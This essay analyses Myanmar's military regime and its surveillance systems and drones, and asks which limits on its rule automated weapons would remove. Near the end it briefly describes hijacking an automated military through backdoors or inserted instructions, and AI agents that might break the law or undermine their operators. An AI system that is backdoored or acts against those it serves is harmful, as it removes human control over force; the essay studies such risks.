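*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) models the period before an opposition has organised. A government decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, such as surveillance and censorship. At the same time, an opposition group decides how much to put into organising. More repression makes the government more likely to stop the group early. If the government doesn't stop the group, more organising makes the government more likely to fall. Better technology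 makes additional effort easier for both sides.

The government represses more when it expects more organising, but the opposition organises less when it expects more repression. Better technology therefore gives the government two reasons to repress more, because it makes repression easier and may also make it easier for opponents to organise. The opposition has a reason to organise more, because organising has become easier, and a reason to organise less, because it expects more repression. In the model, better technology always increases repression and the chance of stopping an opposition early, while the opposition's effort can rise or fall.

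Repression increases even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government reacts to the greater threat. In that case the government is worse off and would prefer to block the technology.

More repression doesn't always make a government safer. Suppose a government stops 50 per cent of opposition movements early and 20 per cent of the others succeed, so its chance of falling is 10 per cent. If new technology lets it stop 60 per cent, but 30 per cent of the others now succeed, its chance of falling rises to 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in the model more repression can either raise or lower the risk.

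The model doesn't cover most of Myanmar's war, because the regime had already failed to prevent mass resistance in 2021. It also has no soldiers who could change sides. Dragu and Lupu acknowledge that rulers must pay people to repress for them and bear the consequences when those people don't follow orders, but they treat this as part of the general cost of repression, which machines could lower.

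The regime's internet policy fits the model better. BNI's *Military Junta Increasingly Uses Surveillance Technology to Suppress Controlled States and Regions* cites a count of up to 357 internet shutdowns in areas where the military is weaker and describes extensive surveillance in areas it controls. Where the regime has few police to make arrests, a working phone network probably helps its opponents more than it helps the regime.

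### What the regime has automated

The best-documented system is a database check on travellers, usually called the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). In 2022 the regime began digitising its paper population records, and by 2023 officials were using them to find wanted people at airports and passport offices. In June 2025, Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* reported that the checks had spread to highways. A medical student who had joined the CDM told Frontier Myanmar that a policeman typed details from bus passengers' identity cards into a tablet. The policeman did not have time to check everyone, so he picked young people from places with strong resistance, such as Rakhine and Magway.

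According to an Eleven Media report that Frontier cites, police in Mandalay Region arrested 1,657 people through these checks between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. Those arrested included alleged deserters from the army and police, as well as people wanted for ordinary crimes.

It is less clear how much of this is automatic. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* says the system uses artificial intelligence and can identify people from their faces alone. But sources told Frontier Myanmar that officials were only checking personal details against the database by hand. Reports also disagree about whether the technology is Chinese or Russian. Mizzima (2026) reports an opposition group's claim that the system combines facial recognition and biometric data from the Chinese company Huawei with Russian software, and lists about 50,000 people. Human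 Rights Myanmar acknowledges that what is known about the regime's surveillance technology comes from leaks, partner organisations and whistleblowers, because the military has not announced it.

Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* (2026) also gives the 50,000 figure, but says the system is not yet fully integrated and officials still rely on informers and handwritten watchlists. It reports that the regime claimed to have digitised 52 million biometric records by late 2023. That claim is probably misleading, because Frontier Myanmar reports that these records came from old paper files and that the regime had taken fingerprints, face images and iris scans from an unknown number of people, probably in the millions. An immigration officer said staff often had to guess what was written on the paper forms.

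The authorities also use cameras and phones for surveillance. Yangon had about 3,000 cameras before the coup, and Fulcrum says the authorities have since arrested protesters after matching their faces to camera footage. Frontier Myanmar's *Junta steps up phone, internet surveillance* reports that a police team works with the state- and military-owned mobile operators to monitor phone users in real time. People still do much of the online monitoring, with pro-military networks looking for critics of the regime. According to military data cited by ACLED, the authorities detained more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026.

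There is less evidence that databases are finding people who avoid the draft. Progressive Voice's *Digital Tyranny* (2025) says the regime is building a national database that will include conscription records, hotel guest lists and airline passengers. BNI's *Nearly 4,000 people from Arakan State reportedly conscripted by junta* cites a monitoring group's count for the year to May 2026 and says soldiers reportedly seized many of the conscripts at checkpoints as they tried to leave the state. It is unclear how many a database identified.

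The PSMS database gives the regime some of the local knowledge that loyal soldiers lacked. In BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, a protest leader in Mandalay says that junior officers don't know who people are, but that checking an identity card number can now raise suspicion.

The people running the checks can still take bribes, however. A striking teacher in Yangon paid a broker with official connections 70,000 kyat, about $16, to find out whether the database listed him as a member of the CDM. It did not, so he could travel without fear. BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* reports extortion at checkpoints that use the system. A policeman who sells information or takes bribes makes the system less useful to the regime, even though he has not defected.

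### How far drones still need pilots

The regime's drones also depend on people. Its converted crop-spraying drones and small camera drones need operators, as well as others to arm, repair and launch them. Its drone directorate exists largely to train these people.

Other armies have automated more than Myanmar's. Vision of Humanity's summary of the 2026 Global Peace Index says Russia has fielded munitions that identify targets without a human operator, and it mentions a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 drones. Russia supplies Myanmar with drones and expertise, so the regime might eventually obtain similar weapons.

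Machines can also take ground. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade overran Russian positions near Lyptsi using armed ground vehicles and drones, with none of its soldiers on the battlefield, as John Severini (2026) describes in Palladium Magazine. But soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere, so the brigade still needed their cooperation, even though they were in less danger.

### Which limits machines would remove

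The table applies this to the main limits on Myanmar's army. The last column is a judgment about machines that could patrol, guard and attack with little human control. The regime does not have such machines.

| Limit on the army | Example from the war | Likely effect of such machines |
|---|---|---|
| Desertion | About 20,000 deserters in 26 months, by the NUG's count | Mostly removed, though operators and mechanics could still leave |
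| Recruitment | A draft of about 4,800 people a month | Mostly removed, but the regime would have to buy or build machines |
| False reporting | Officers hid missing men to collect their pay | Reduced, though officials could still falsify records and repairs |
| Surrendered weapons | The Three Brotherhood Alliance said it took eight tanks in three months | Uncertain: machines would not surrender, but opponents could capture them |
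| Leaks to the enemy | Defectors' information helped Karen fighters take two outposts | Reduced, because fewer people would know the plans |
| Fuel and imports | Jet fuel, Russian parts and Chinese drones | Remains, and dependence on imported electronics would grow |
| Money | Shortages of foreign currency for jet fuel | Remains, though wages might fall |
| Technicians | Russian specialists maintain the aircraft | Remains, with fewer people able to replace them |
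| A patron's leverage | China tightened drone exports and blockaded Kokang | Remains, and probably grows |
| Holding ground | Retaken towns without working administrations | Guarding becomes easier, but governing remains |

The most important change automation would bring is in recruitment. The army lost its small hill bases largely because it had too few soldiers to defend or reinforce them. Machines could have guarded some of those posts, and the regime would not have needed to abduct young men to replace its losses.

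Automation would make less difference to holding territory. A machine could watch the road into a Sagaing village, but it could not persuade teachers and clerks to return to work. Arnold finds that drones have been less useful outside concentrated battles in and around towns, and doubts that they can pacify large rural areas. More autonomous machines might do better, but the regime would still need to know which villagers were helping the resistance.

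*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) distinguishes between recognising a known suspect and predicting who among millions might be dangerous. A system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people for ten real threats would wrongly flag about 10,000 others. If the regime raises the threshold for flagging someone to reduce false alarms, it misses more real opponents. The paper argues that better AI cannot remove this trade-off, because dissidents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate data to please their superiors.

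The size of the false-alarm problem depends on how accurate the system is and how common opponents are. In Sagaing, where much of the population supports the resistance, a system used to identify supporters would flag many real ones. A regime willing to burn whole villages may also care little about false alarms.

### New weaknesses

Jamming has stopped many of the resistance's drones in Myanmar, and could stop the regime's too. Machines that choose their own targets would depend less on a radio link, but would be harder to call back after a mistake. Opponents could capture machines and reuse them, as the Three Brotherhood armies used captured artillery to attack further bases. A manufacturer could make reuse harder by locking the controls.

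Hacking could damage an automated army more than defection damages a human one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that someone could take over an automated military through a cyber-attack, a hidden backdoor or instructions an insider had inserted. A battalion would defect only if its commander and many of his men took the risk together, whereas one intruder who got into a shared control system might turn hundreds of machines at once.

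The few operators an automated force still needed could also refuse to work. Each refusal would do more damage than one private's desertion, but a ruler could more easily watch and reward a small group. Myanmar's air force, the nearest comparison, seems to have kept most of the crews it needed, so its record gives little reason to think operators would be more likely to refuse than infantrymen.

### Obedience without loyalty

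The comparison with Myanmar's army is limited because its soldiers were loyal, or at least obedient, but scarce, while machines might be plentiful and have no loyalty at all. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that a regime cannot punish autonomous AI agents or win them over, and that they might break the law or undermine the regime. An officer in Naypyitaw obeys partly because he fears prison and wants to keep his income. Neither motive would influence a machine, so a ruler would have to rely on its design and on control over who could give it orders.

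Automated enforcement could make rivals within the regime more dangerous. Min Aung Hlaing's commanders hesitated to remove him partly because they feared splitting the army. If a rival could take over the machines by changing who has access, he would not need to win over dozens of commanders. Myanmar's war offers no evidence about this, because even its drones belong to units that people command.

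### Does Myanmar reassure or warn?

The reassuring view is that obedience was not enough to hold the country. Myanmar's army kept obeying orders, yet it lost Lashio, most of Rakhine and much of the countryside. An army of obedient machines would also need fuel, parts and money, and could also face opponents with cheap drones and their own territory.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give another reason for doubt. Iran's AI-driven street cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and the two say the regime survived instead through extreme violence, including live fire and the use of foreign militias. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also questions the assumption that AI favours autocracies.

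The warning view rests on the same events. Iran's rulers needed men willing to shoot, and armed machines could do some of the shooting. Myanmar's army lost ground mainly where it had too few soldiers, so machines might have saved many of its bases. The army also fought on for years with poorly motivated conscripts, which suggests that a regime may not need very good enforcers if it has enough of them.

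The warning is probably stronger for people living under such a regime. Machines would mostly remove the limits that came from the population, such as young men avoiding the draft, soldiers deserting and defectors describing their old bases. Many of the remaining limits would give leverage to foreign suppliers instead. Strikers could still cut tax revenue and close banks, but Arnold notes that the regime also has substantial income from oil and gas. Foreign suppliers could withhold parts or fuel, but they would do so for their own reasons. China used its leverage most forcefully in 2024 and 2025, mainly against the regime's opponents.
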